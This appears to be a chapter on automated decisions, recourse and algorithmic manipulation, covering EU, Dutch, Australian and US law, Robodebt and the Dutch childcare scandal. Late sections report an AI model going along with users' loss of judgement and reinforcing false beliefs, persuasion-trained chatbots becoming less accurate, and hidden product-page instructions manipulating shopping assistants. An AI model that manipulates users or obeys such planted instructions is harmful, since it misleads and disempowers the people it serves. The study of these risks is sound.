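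People can have any one of these powers without the others. The car-loan applicant who scored 190 after missing payments while in hospital knows the reasons for the refusal, because a letter named the missed payments, but they cannot contest it if nobody reads their reply. They also have hardly any recourse. On Equifax's teaching scorecard, they gain 20 points after a year on the electoral register, then no more until they have been on it for more than five years. Their score will therefore stay at 210 for about four years, below the lender's threshold of 230, however carefully they pay their bills.

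### Learning the reasons

The EU's leading ruling on reasons for automated decisions is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the firm challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

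In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. CK asked Vienna's city authorities to enforce the decision, but they thought the firm had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information the firm had to give her. The expert's list included the data used, the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

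The Court of Justice took a different view, holding that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, because few people could make much use of either. But a firm cannot refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no legal force, adds that they must also be able to understand how the firm used them.

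The Court held that the main purpose of this right is to let people use their other rights under Article 22, to give their view and contest the decision. For the loan applicant, one sentence would be enough: "If you had made every payment on time, you would have scored 250 and a member of staff would have looked at your application." The applicant would then know that the missed payments decided the outcome and that they should write about the hospital stay.

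The ruling does less to help people find out whether an explanation is true. CK had good reason to doubt hers, and the Court held that the firm must explain why its two results differed. But if a firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it hands it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The compromise is sensible, but the person may have to rely on an official's account of what the formula contains. The ruling also came more than five years after CK had won in the Austrian court.

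CK's right is limited to solely automated decisions, which include a score that a lender draws on strongly, as the Court held in the SCHUFA case. A bank could try to avoid it by giving an employee a real part in each decision. Article 86 of the AI Act closes some of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk AI system, such as software for assessing creditworthiness, entitlement to public benefits, or visa and asylum applications. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They keep this right even after a careful human review, which in Britain removes the applicant's safeguards.

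Article 86 also has gaps. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source for solely automated decisions. Software that only carries out rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a bank that scores applicants with a points table written by its staff may not have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Like the notices that Colorado's law requires, Article 86 entitles applicants to an explanation but does not oblige anyone to consider their response.

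### Models that nobody can explain

Both laws assume that someone can work out the reasons for a decision. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined that assumption in draft guidance published on 21 April 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, and a specific one to people who ask about their own case. The specific explanation should cover the data that influenced the decision, the weight of each factor, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data led to the result.

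According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), organisations normally have a month to reply to a request for an explanation. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) also wants explanations to be in plain language. It cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear, and gives the example of a bad explanation in which a loan applicant is told that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1".

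The AP ranks models by how easily people can explain them. A formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre is easy to explain because each extra square metre adds the same amount. Large scorecards and many machine-learning models need extra techniques. Some estimate how much each factor contributed to a result. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the person's data would have had to differ to lead to a different result, much as the Court of Justice suggested. The AP considers the most complex models "opaque" and sees no current technique that explains their decisions well enough. An organisation must therefore establish whether it can explain a model before using it. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque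 models are unlikely to meet their duties under the GDPR.

This looks stricter than the Court's ruling. Anyone with access to a model can run it on the applicant's real record and on a changed one, then report the difference without knowing how the model works. But one comparison reveals little about a model that behaves irregularly. Such a model might refuse an applicant at an income of £36,000, approve them at £44,000 and refuse them again at £46,000. Telling the applicant that they would have got the loan on £44,000 would be true, but it would mislead them if they then found a job at £46,000. The AP cites research that found no existing technique complete enough for a person to check the decision, so it expects organisations to add further information.

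The draft also rules out asking a language model for its reasons, which is the easiest way to get them. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how it got there. A bank could use a language model to read discharge letters and consider facts that no scorecard lists, but it could not properly show an applicant why the model discounted their letter. The bank could easily give a scorecard's reasons, but a scorecard cannot read the letter. Under the draft, the safest course would be for an employee to decide whenever a letter arrives.

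Organisations may shorten an explanation to protect trade secrets or prevent applicants from gaming the system, but they may not withhold it altogether. They have to be specific about the risk of giving a full explanation, and tell the person that they have left something out and why.

The draft gives the example of a man in Finland who asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. He could not change either fact to get the loan, but the explanation gave him a ground for complaint, and in 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ordered the lender to stop scoring people this way.

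People are unlikely to contest a decision if they don't know their rights. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes a survey for the AP in which nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to human intervention. Some companies don't know the rules either. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) describes a check of 29 debt collectors that the AP published in October 2026. Collectors search social media and public registers for information on debtors, estimate their chance of recovering the money, and leave some decisions entirely to software. The AP thinks prohibited automated decisions are probably already widespread in the industry, because collectors often don't know which rules apply. The trade association agreed that a person should assess decisions with serious consequences, but said it could not judge whether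 the sample reflected its members' practice.

### Notice without a right of reply

Australia's new duty requires much less than the EU's rules. From 10 December 2026, organisations must list in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their automated decision-making programs use, the kinds of significant decisions the programs make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly, according to the *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation document from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC.

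The duty covers ordinary rule-based software as well as AI, and it still applies when an employee makes the final decision. The regulator's examples, listed in Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), include loans, insurance, government benefits and housing assistance. But the OAIC points out that the duty gives people no right to contest a decision or request information, and that organisations need not notify anyone. Western Australia's own privacy law goes further, and since 1 July 2026 the bodies it covers have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the process on request and let them ask for human intervention.

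Under the federal duty, the loan applicant could read that the bank uses repayment records to assess credit applications. They would not learn that the bank refused them because of missed payments, or that making every payment on time would have raised their score by 60 points. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) summarises the regulator's final guidance as encouraging organisations to write policies that help people request more information and challenge decisions. The guidance isn't binding, but breaches of the duty can lead to civil penalties.

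Australian agencies have a poor record of disclosing such systems voluntarily or under older rules. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed 23 agencies that had statutory authority to automate decisions. Only 17% (about four agencies) disclosed that they did so in the information they must publish under freedom of information law. Another 9% (about two) probably automated decisions without disclosing it there, and the reviewers could not tell whether the remaining 74% (about 17) automated decisions.

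### Having a challenge heard

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) draw on the tradition of due process to argue that people need a right to contest individual decisions, in addition to rules that govern automated systems in advance. Most American proposals at the time concentrated on the rules.

A legislature creating a right to contest automated decisions can prescribe the procedure in detail or set a general standard. It must also decide whether to regulate only the procedure or also specify when the challenger should win. Kaminski and Urban illustrate the four combinations of these choices with existing laws.

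| | The law regulates only the procedure | The law also says when the challenger should win |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US counter-notices against copyright complaints | US credit card billing disputes |
| General standard | The GDPR's right to contest | The EU's right to be forgotten |

Under American copyright law, a user whose post a platform has removed after a complaint can send a counter-notice. To keep its legal immunity, the platform must then restore the post within 14 working days unless the complainant goes to court, but it does not have to judge who is right. A credit card customer can dispute a charge by writing to the card company within 60 days. The company must investigate, may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, and must correct any billing error it finds, as the statute defines one. The right to be forgotten lets people ask a search engine to drop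 results about them, under a general test that weighs their privacy against the public's interest in the information.

The GDPR's right to contest is the vaguest of the four. Article 22 does not specify what evidence the organisation must consider, what happens to the decision during the challenge or on what grounds the person should win. The bank may therefore acknowledge the discharge letter, call the refusal consistent with its policy and claim to have heard the challenge.

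Suppose instead that a legislature applied the credit card rules to loans. The applicant would have a deadline for disputing the refusal, and the statute might require lenders to disregard payments missed in hospital. The applicant would no longer depend on a sympathetic reviewer. But the next applicant might have missed payments because a flood destroyed their home, which the statute might not cover. A general standard can cover reasons nobody foresaw, but it leaves the lender to judge a complaint against itself. A law could combine the two by listing some grounds that bind the lender and letting an outside body decide on any others.

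The rule against collecting a debt while it is disputed may matter most outside lending. A person refused a loan goes without it whether or not the bank is still considering their challenge, but a benefit claimant who disputes a debt can lose money while they wait, and may pay just to end the dispute.

### Getting a different result by acting

Computer scientists treat recourse as an optimisation problem. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) count only changes to inputs that a person can act on, such as income but not age, as recourse. They argue that a person without recourse lacks agency over a decision that affects their livelihood.

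Let x be the person's record and f the model. A(x) is the set of changes open to that person, and cost(a) measures how hard a change a would be for them. The task is then:

Minimise cost(a) over all a in A(x), such that f(x + a) = approval

If no change in A(x) produces approval, the person has no recourse.

Take a lender that approves anyone who scores at least 20 on this formula:

Score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 4 × late payments + 2 × years at address

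An applicant who earns £36,000, with one late payment and one year at their address, scores 18 − 4 + 2 = 16, which is four points short. They could make up the difference by earning £8,000 more or staying at the address for two more years. The late payment would be a good explanation of the refusal, since without it they would also have scored 20. But they cannot erase a correct record, so that change is not in A(x).

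The applicant could also combine the two routes by staying one more year and earning £4,000 more. Which route is easiest depends on their circumstances. If overtime could bring in the first £4,000 but the rest would require a new job, the combination may well be best. The lender doesn't know these circumstances, so it is better to offer several options than to calculate a single best one. Ustun and colleagues built software that produces a list of options for a given model and person.

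Some people can do nothing to change a refusal. Suppose the lender stops adding points after five years at an address. A pensioner with a fixed income of £24,000 and one late payment scores 10 after one year, then 12, 14, 16 and 18 over the next four. Further years add nothing, so the formula will refuse them for as long as the late payment stays on file. Kothari, Kulynych, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, call this a fixed prediction. Their test finds every record a person could reach from their current one and checks whether the model refuses them all. This example has only five records, so the check can be done by hand, but most real models need software.

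The test is useful because ordinary search methods may miss a route that exists or recommend one that the person cannot take, and these failures can be hard to detect. Kothari and colleagues applied their test to models built from real lending data and found people whom the models would permanently lock out of credit. An auditor can run the test without seeing the formula, as long as the lender lets them submit records and see the results, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse it.

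A lender could easily miss the pensioner's problem, because the formula may predict very well. Ustun and colleagues found that common choices in building a model can significantly change how much recourse it offers. Here, counting up to six years instead of five would bring the pensioner to exactly 20. A lender may have good reason to refuse someone who could never afford the repayments. But it should know when an applicant can do nothing to change the score, because that person has the strongest claim to have somebody read their letter.

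Recourse also invites gaming. The applicant on £36,000 could take a sham job with a friend for £8,000 a year and hand the money back, which would raise the score by four points without making them more likely to repay. Lenders may respond by hiding the weights or by using facts that people can't easily change, such as age, but both responses take recourse away from honest applicants. Checking the claimed income would be better. Staying at the same address for two years is honest, but it may not make anyone a better borrower either, because settled people may repay more often only because they have steadier jobs.

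The same four points are much harder for some people to gain than for others. Somebody with a second trade might earn the extra £8,000 at weekends, but a person caring for a sick parent could not. Staying two more years at an address is easy in a pleasant flat but may be dangerous for someone living with a violent partner. A formula that gives everyone recourse in principle can therefore still exclude people in the hardest circumstances.

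Advice on recourse can also become outdated. If the lender raises the pass mark from 20 to 24 during the two years the applicant is waiting, the applicant will be refused despite following the advice. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, as banks do with quoted interest rates. Even then, recourse does not change the criteria. The applicant who thinks a payment missed while in hospital should not count may get the loan by earning more, but the lender will still count such payments against other patients.

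### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A claimant's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they reported themselves, while the tax office held yearly totals from employers. Software compared the two and asked the person to explain any difference. If they did not reply or could not supply the details, it spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

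Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months without a job. They earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing for the second. The software would average their earnings over all 26 fortnights, treat them as having failed to report A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and calculate a debt even though they had reported everything correctly.

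Staff had previously tended to get earnings records from employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the scheme's early letters left out its helpline number. The department took money from some people's tax refunds and passed other debts to private collectors. Rules like those for American credit card disputes would have stopped the department from collecting a contested debt while it investigated.

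Claimants could appeal, and some won. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held in several cases that average income could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed against them nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department reduced it to zero, and her case ended without a ruling on the method. In November 2019 the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that her debt was unlawful.

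By then it had raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government promised refunds in 2020, and in 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The notice duty that starts in December 2026 would have required the department to mention such software in its privacy policy, but it would not have helped people find the old payslips they needed to contest a debt.

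### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped choose which parents to investigate, but officials and courts did most of the harm that followed. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and costs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk model the authority used from 2013 to select applications for manual checks. The model learned from past cases and treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials who checked high-scoring applications could not see why the model had selected them, so they could not explain the selection to parents.

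Parents under investigation had to prove their entitlement with contracts, invoices and evidence that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. If a signature was missing or a small part of their share was unpaid, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A mistake over a few hundred euros could leave a family owing tens of thousands. Officials decided that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in affordable instalments.

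Many parents appealed, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that the law required full repayment. The judges who heard the appeals therefore believed they had no power to reduce the debts. Better explanations of the risk model's results would not have changed that, though they might have revealed the use of nationality years earlier.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. It promised victims at least €30,000 each and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. In 2021 the AP fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

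Welingelichte Kringen reports in *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP* that the AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, thinks the lessons are clear but the response has lagged, mainly for lack of firm rules and enforcement. The AP also suspects that some organisations register AI systems as ordinary algorithms, which face lighter rules. People affected by these systems would have little reason to think that Article 86 entitled them to an explanation.

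## Systems that steer people's choices

When a lender refuses a car loan, the lender makes the decision. If the applicant then looks for money elsewhere, the choice is theirs, but software may influence it. The legal scholar Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, calls this kind of influence decision guidance, because the software makes suggestions and the person chooses. Laws on solely automated decisions rarely cover such guidance.

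Suppose someone in the EU is refused a car loan and opens a lending app. The app's software has learned that this customer tends to accept offers late at night, soon after going overdrawn. It waits for such a night to show a button offering €8,000 over three years, with the 35% interest rate on the next screen. The customer accepts and will pay about €5,000 in interest. A credit union would have lent them the same sum at 9%, for about €1,200 in interest.

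A customer who wanted a car, chose a loan and got both has kept their power to act. Their authenticity is in doubt, because the motives they acted on may not have been their own.

### Nudges and hypernudges

The app nudged the customer. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how choices are arranged that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Persuasion would have meant openly giving the customer reasons or information and leaving them to weigh it, and coercion would have meant leaving them no acceptable alternative.

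Yeung uses "hypernudge" for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to each person, using data about them and other people. Yeung contrasts Google Maps with a speed hump, which never changes and slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. Google Maps suggests a route, tracks the car and the traffic, and works out a new route if the driver ignores a turn. If a customer ignores a lending app's offer at midnight, the app might send another at seven in the morning and use the response to help time its offers to other customers.

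A change to Facebook's feed also differs from a speed hump in scale, since it can affect millions of people at once rather than one or two cars. Yeung cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to see whether other people's emotions would change what they posted.

Critics of nudging worry that a company or government may use it for bad ends. Yeung also discusses a second objection, that a nudge which exploits a mental weakness bypasses a person's reasoning even if the end is good. This objection is harder to limit to harmful nudges, because it seems to apply to nudging people toward fruit as well as toward a loan.

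Yeung considers hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but personalisation may add less than she suggests. In an experiment that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had little effect on how persuasive they were. Training the models to persuade had a much larger effect, and the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. However, the experiment tested what people believed after one conversation, whereas the lending app has months to learn when a particular customer gives in. Learning that may well be easier than changing the customer's mind.

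### Hidden and disclosed influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), includes the case of advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. The lending app also fits the definition, since the software timed the offer for a moment of weakness and the customer doesn't know why it came then.

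Covertness matters because people can weigh an influence that they notice. But suppose the app prints a sentence above the button: "We sent this now because you often accept offers when you are overdrawn." The customer understands this and accepts anyway, as most customers did before. The influence is no longer hidden, so it doesn't count as manipulation under this definition, even though the app exploits the same weakness with the same result.

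In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which medical treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The form had one option already selected, and this still affected people's choices when they were told about the preselection.

One reply is that people can know about an influence without noticing it when it affects them. A customer who read about the app's timing in its terms and conditions in March will not be thinking of it one night in June. This is a good argument against burying disclosures, but it doesn't apply when the disclosure is right above the button.

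Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden and defines it as careless influence. The manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see what they have reason to do. On this view, a lending app that times its offers only to increase sales is manipulative even if it discloses the timing. The definition also covers a great deal of ordinary advertising, and no legislature is likely to ban all of it. Still, the choice of definition matters in practice because a company can comply with a rule against hidden influence by adding a notice.

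### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices. Points (a) and (b), which have applied since February 2025, deal with steering people's choices. Both cover selling, supplying or using an AI system, and each ban applies only if every element in the relevant column below is present. A company that breaks either one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

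| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort it materially | The same |
| Decision | The person is appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and makes one they would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement |
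| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

The lending app learned when to send its offers, so it counts as an AI system. Subliminal techniques under point (a) are those that people cannot perceive, such as an image that flashes past too quickly, so the app's method would have to count as manipulative instead. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anybody intending it. The Act's preamble also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist, so the sentence above the button would not necessarily protect the lender. On this point, the law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues.

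The requirement about the decision is harder to meet. The lender could say that the customer was able to read the interest rate on the next screen. A regulator would also have to show that the customer would otherwise have decided differently. If the lender tests offers at different hours, its results are probably the best evidence because they show how many more people accept at midnight, but the customer has no access to them.

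The customer will pay almost €4,000 more than necessary. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, context, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the people affected are. That sum could well be significant for somebody who is already overdrawn, but perhaps not for a surgeon who forgot to move money between accounts. The same technique could therefore be illegal when used on one customer and legal when used on the other.

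Point (b) may not cover the app's customer, although it seems designed for cases like this one. The guidelines give the example of software that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a desperate financial situation. This customer may instead have a decent income and a habit of borrowing at midnight. That weakness is personal and temporary, and not obviously due to a "social or economic situation". A hypernudge works by finding such individual weaknesses, most of which legislators have not listed.

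The harm threshold has attracted the most criticism. The 2021 draft covered only physical and psychological harm, and the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. The final Act partly addresses this by including financial harm and mentioning in its preamble harm that accumulates over time. But if a shopping app gets a million customers to spend €20 each on things they didn't want, no customer has suffered significant harm, even though the total is €20 million. A regulator could argue under point (a) that the customers were harmed as a group, but point (b) does not mention groups.

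The threshold can reasonably be defended. Without it, fines of this size might threaten any advertiser who used a learning system, and the guidelines treat open persuasion that respects people's choices as lawful. Consumer law can deal with lesser steering. But the threshold shows that the article mainly protects people from the consequences of manipulation. If the app had tricked the customer into taking the credit union's 9% loan, they would have been manipulated just as much, but the ban would not apply.

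### Interfaces and feeds

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. The ban has no harm threshold, but it applies only to platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it doesn't cover a lender that sells its own loans through its own app. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the article also leaves out practices already covered by the GDPR or by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices.

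The Act also requires platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version that is not based on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of a feed without profiling, because the apps had been returning them to the profiled one.

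Switching off an algorithmic feed may also fail to undo its effects. In an experiment that Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2026, active American users of X were randomly assigned to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but those who moved away from it showed no comparable shift in the other direction. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off.

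The experiment covered only one platform in one year. Newspapers also change people's minds, so a change of opinion doesn't by itself show that the new opinions were inauthentic. That depends on whether users would endorse the way they formed them, which the experiment didn't test. The results do suggest that a right to an unprofiled feed protects new users better than it protects people whose list of followed accounts the algorithm has already shaped.

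### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices and fill several of these gaps. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports the Commission's finding that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps used manipulative tactics, at an estimated cost to consumers of €10.3 billion a year.

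Article 10 of the proposal uses the wording of the Digital Services Act but applies it to every business with an online interface, including the lending app, and requires no proof of significant harm. According to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal also lists 62 practices that are always unfair. Ten are "dark patterns", or manipulative interface designs, such as presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add more patterns itself. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to extend to offline practices too.

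The lender could still argue that Article 10 covers how a screen looks, not when it appears. The better reading is that "operating" an interface includes choosing when to show it, but a court would have to decide. The proposal also recognises that a consumer's vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, which suits a customer with a midnight habit better than the AI Act's list does. However, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the proposal omits the general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment favoured. The proposal's ban on profiled advertising covers only minors and sensitive data.

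The proposal mostly relies on an off switch for designs that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling. Writing for the campaign group EDRi, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves too much to users. The criticism seems fair, since the people who find a feature hardest to resist are probably the least likely to turn it off. An off switch respects users who like the feature, but so would keeping it off until they ask for it.

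The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. If they adopt it, the rules will apply 12 months after it enters into force. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases that the Commission handles itself.

### Undisclosed objectives in the United States

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on AI systems steered towards objectives that users don't know about. The statement relies on an existing ban on deceptive business conduct. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best and most accurate output possible, so a company that secretly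 steers the output towards another goal misleads them.

This is close to Susser and colleagues' idea of manipulation and has the same limit. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. A chatbot that disclosed that it favours its owner's loans would probably not count as deceptive, even if it persuaded many people to take one.

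The research group TechFreedom (2026) objects that the proposal assumes a company made a representation, although the FTC's own policy requires the agency to find that it did, with evidence of how consumers understood any implied claim. The FTC says that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI output without checking it. That may show people trust these systems, but it doesn't show what the companies claimed.

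The agency appears to be targeting mainly political steering. The FTC (2026) announced the proposal as a response to companies that distort output for ideological ends, and cited Colorado's AI law as an example of state pressure to do so, although the revised Act has dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that steering may be deceptive whatever the developer's motive, so the reasoning would also cover steering meant to sell loans. Comments closed on 31 July, and Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that in mid-October the FTC still listed the statement as proposed.

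### Handing a choice to an assistant

People also hand choices to software deliberately. One condition for this to count as using their agency is that they can take the choice back. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, adds a test, adapted from the philosopher Joseph Raz, of whether a tool leaves people able to plan rationally, with enough options, and free from interference and manipulation.

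Danaher wrote the chapter using a program that blocked distracting websites. The program removed options, but it served a goal that Danaher had set and would otherwise have missed. Recommendations can help in a similar way, because nobody can choose sensibly from ten million films in random order. But the company behind a tool keeps control of it and may choose the options to serve its own interests.

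Danaher's most useful idea here is "micro-domination", which comes from Tom O'Shea's work on disability. Someone who relies on carers to get up, wash, eat and go out depends on many small decisions by other people. Each is too minor to take to a court or tribunal, but together they largely determine the person's life. Danaher thinks the same could happen to people who let software choose their route, news and evening film. Rights to an explanation or human review would do little for them, because those rights apply to one significant decision at a time.

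A sceptic would answer that churches and states once shaped people's choices from birth to death, with far less variety. Danaher largely accepts this, but thinks software that adapts to each person faster than they can notice may be something new.

The Digital Fairness Act would regulate AI assistants that make purchases. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), users would have to choose at the start whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a set price) or none, and could change that choice at any time. If the assistant's provider earns money for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the assistant would have to say so and ask for confirmation, even if the user had chosen not to confirm any contracts.

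This loyalty rule is sensible, because people who let a loyal assistant decide are still pursuing their own ends, while an assistant on commission may be pursuing somebody else's. But the rule leaves out financial services, so an assistant could buy the car under these protections and arrange the loan without them. William Fry also notes that the proposal's ban on dark patterns does not address sellers who manipulate the assistant itself, for instance with instructions hidden on a product page. The buyer would then end up with something they didn't want, even though nobody had interfered with their beliefs or motives.

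### What happened in 1.5 million conversations

An assistant that is loyal to its user can still take over too many of the user's decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to leave the user with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that should express their values. When the rating was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that this had happened, such as regret.

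| What the user might lose | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Their own moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions in line with their values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development, the most common topic.

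Hardly any of this was manipulation in the sense of the laws above. Anthropic says in its summary that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude went along with it. Users asked what to say to a partner, and Claude wrote the message. Some sent it and then wrote back that "it wasn't me". Prunkl favours testing authenticity by whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on it, and these users came close to saying they did.

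The users who had come to believe conspiracy theories are harder cases for that test. Most of them kept believing the theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. If asked to reflect, they would probably have endorsed everything they had done. Reflection is therefore a poor guide when it relies on false beliefs.

Users' ratings were misleading for a similar reason. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average once users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations well. These ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answer people would prefer, and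 found that choosing answers by its scores barely changed how often disempowering ones appeared.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was new models, more trusting users or a change in who left ratings.

The figures are rough. Anthropic reports that its rating model was within one level of human raters in over 95% of cases, which isn't demanding on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would fail that test only on the severe cases. Signs of real effects are probably undercounted, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. On the other hand, the potential for disempowerment does not always lead to harm. A person who struggles to find words may express their values better with a drafted message than without one, and Sharma and colleagues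 say that deferring to somebody is not always disempowering. The results also come from one company's assistant, and newer models may behave differently.

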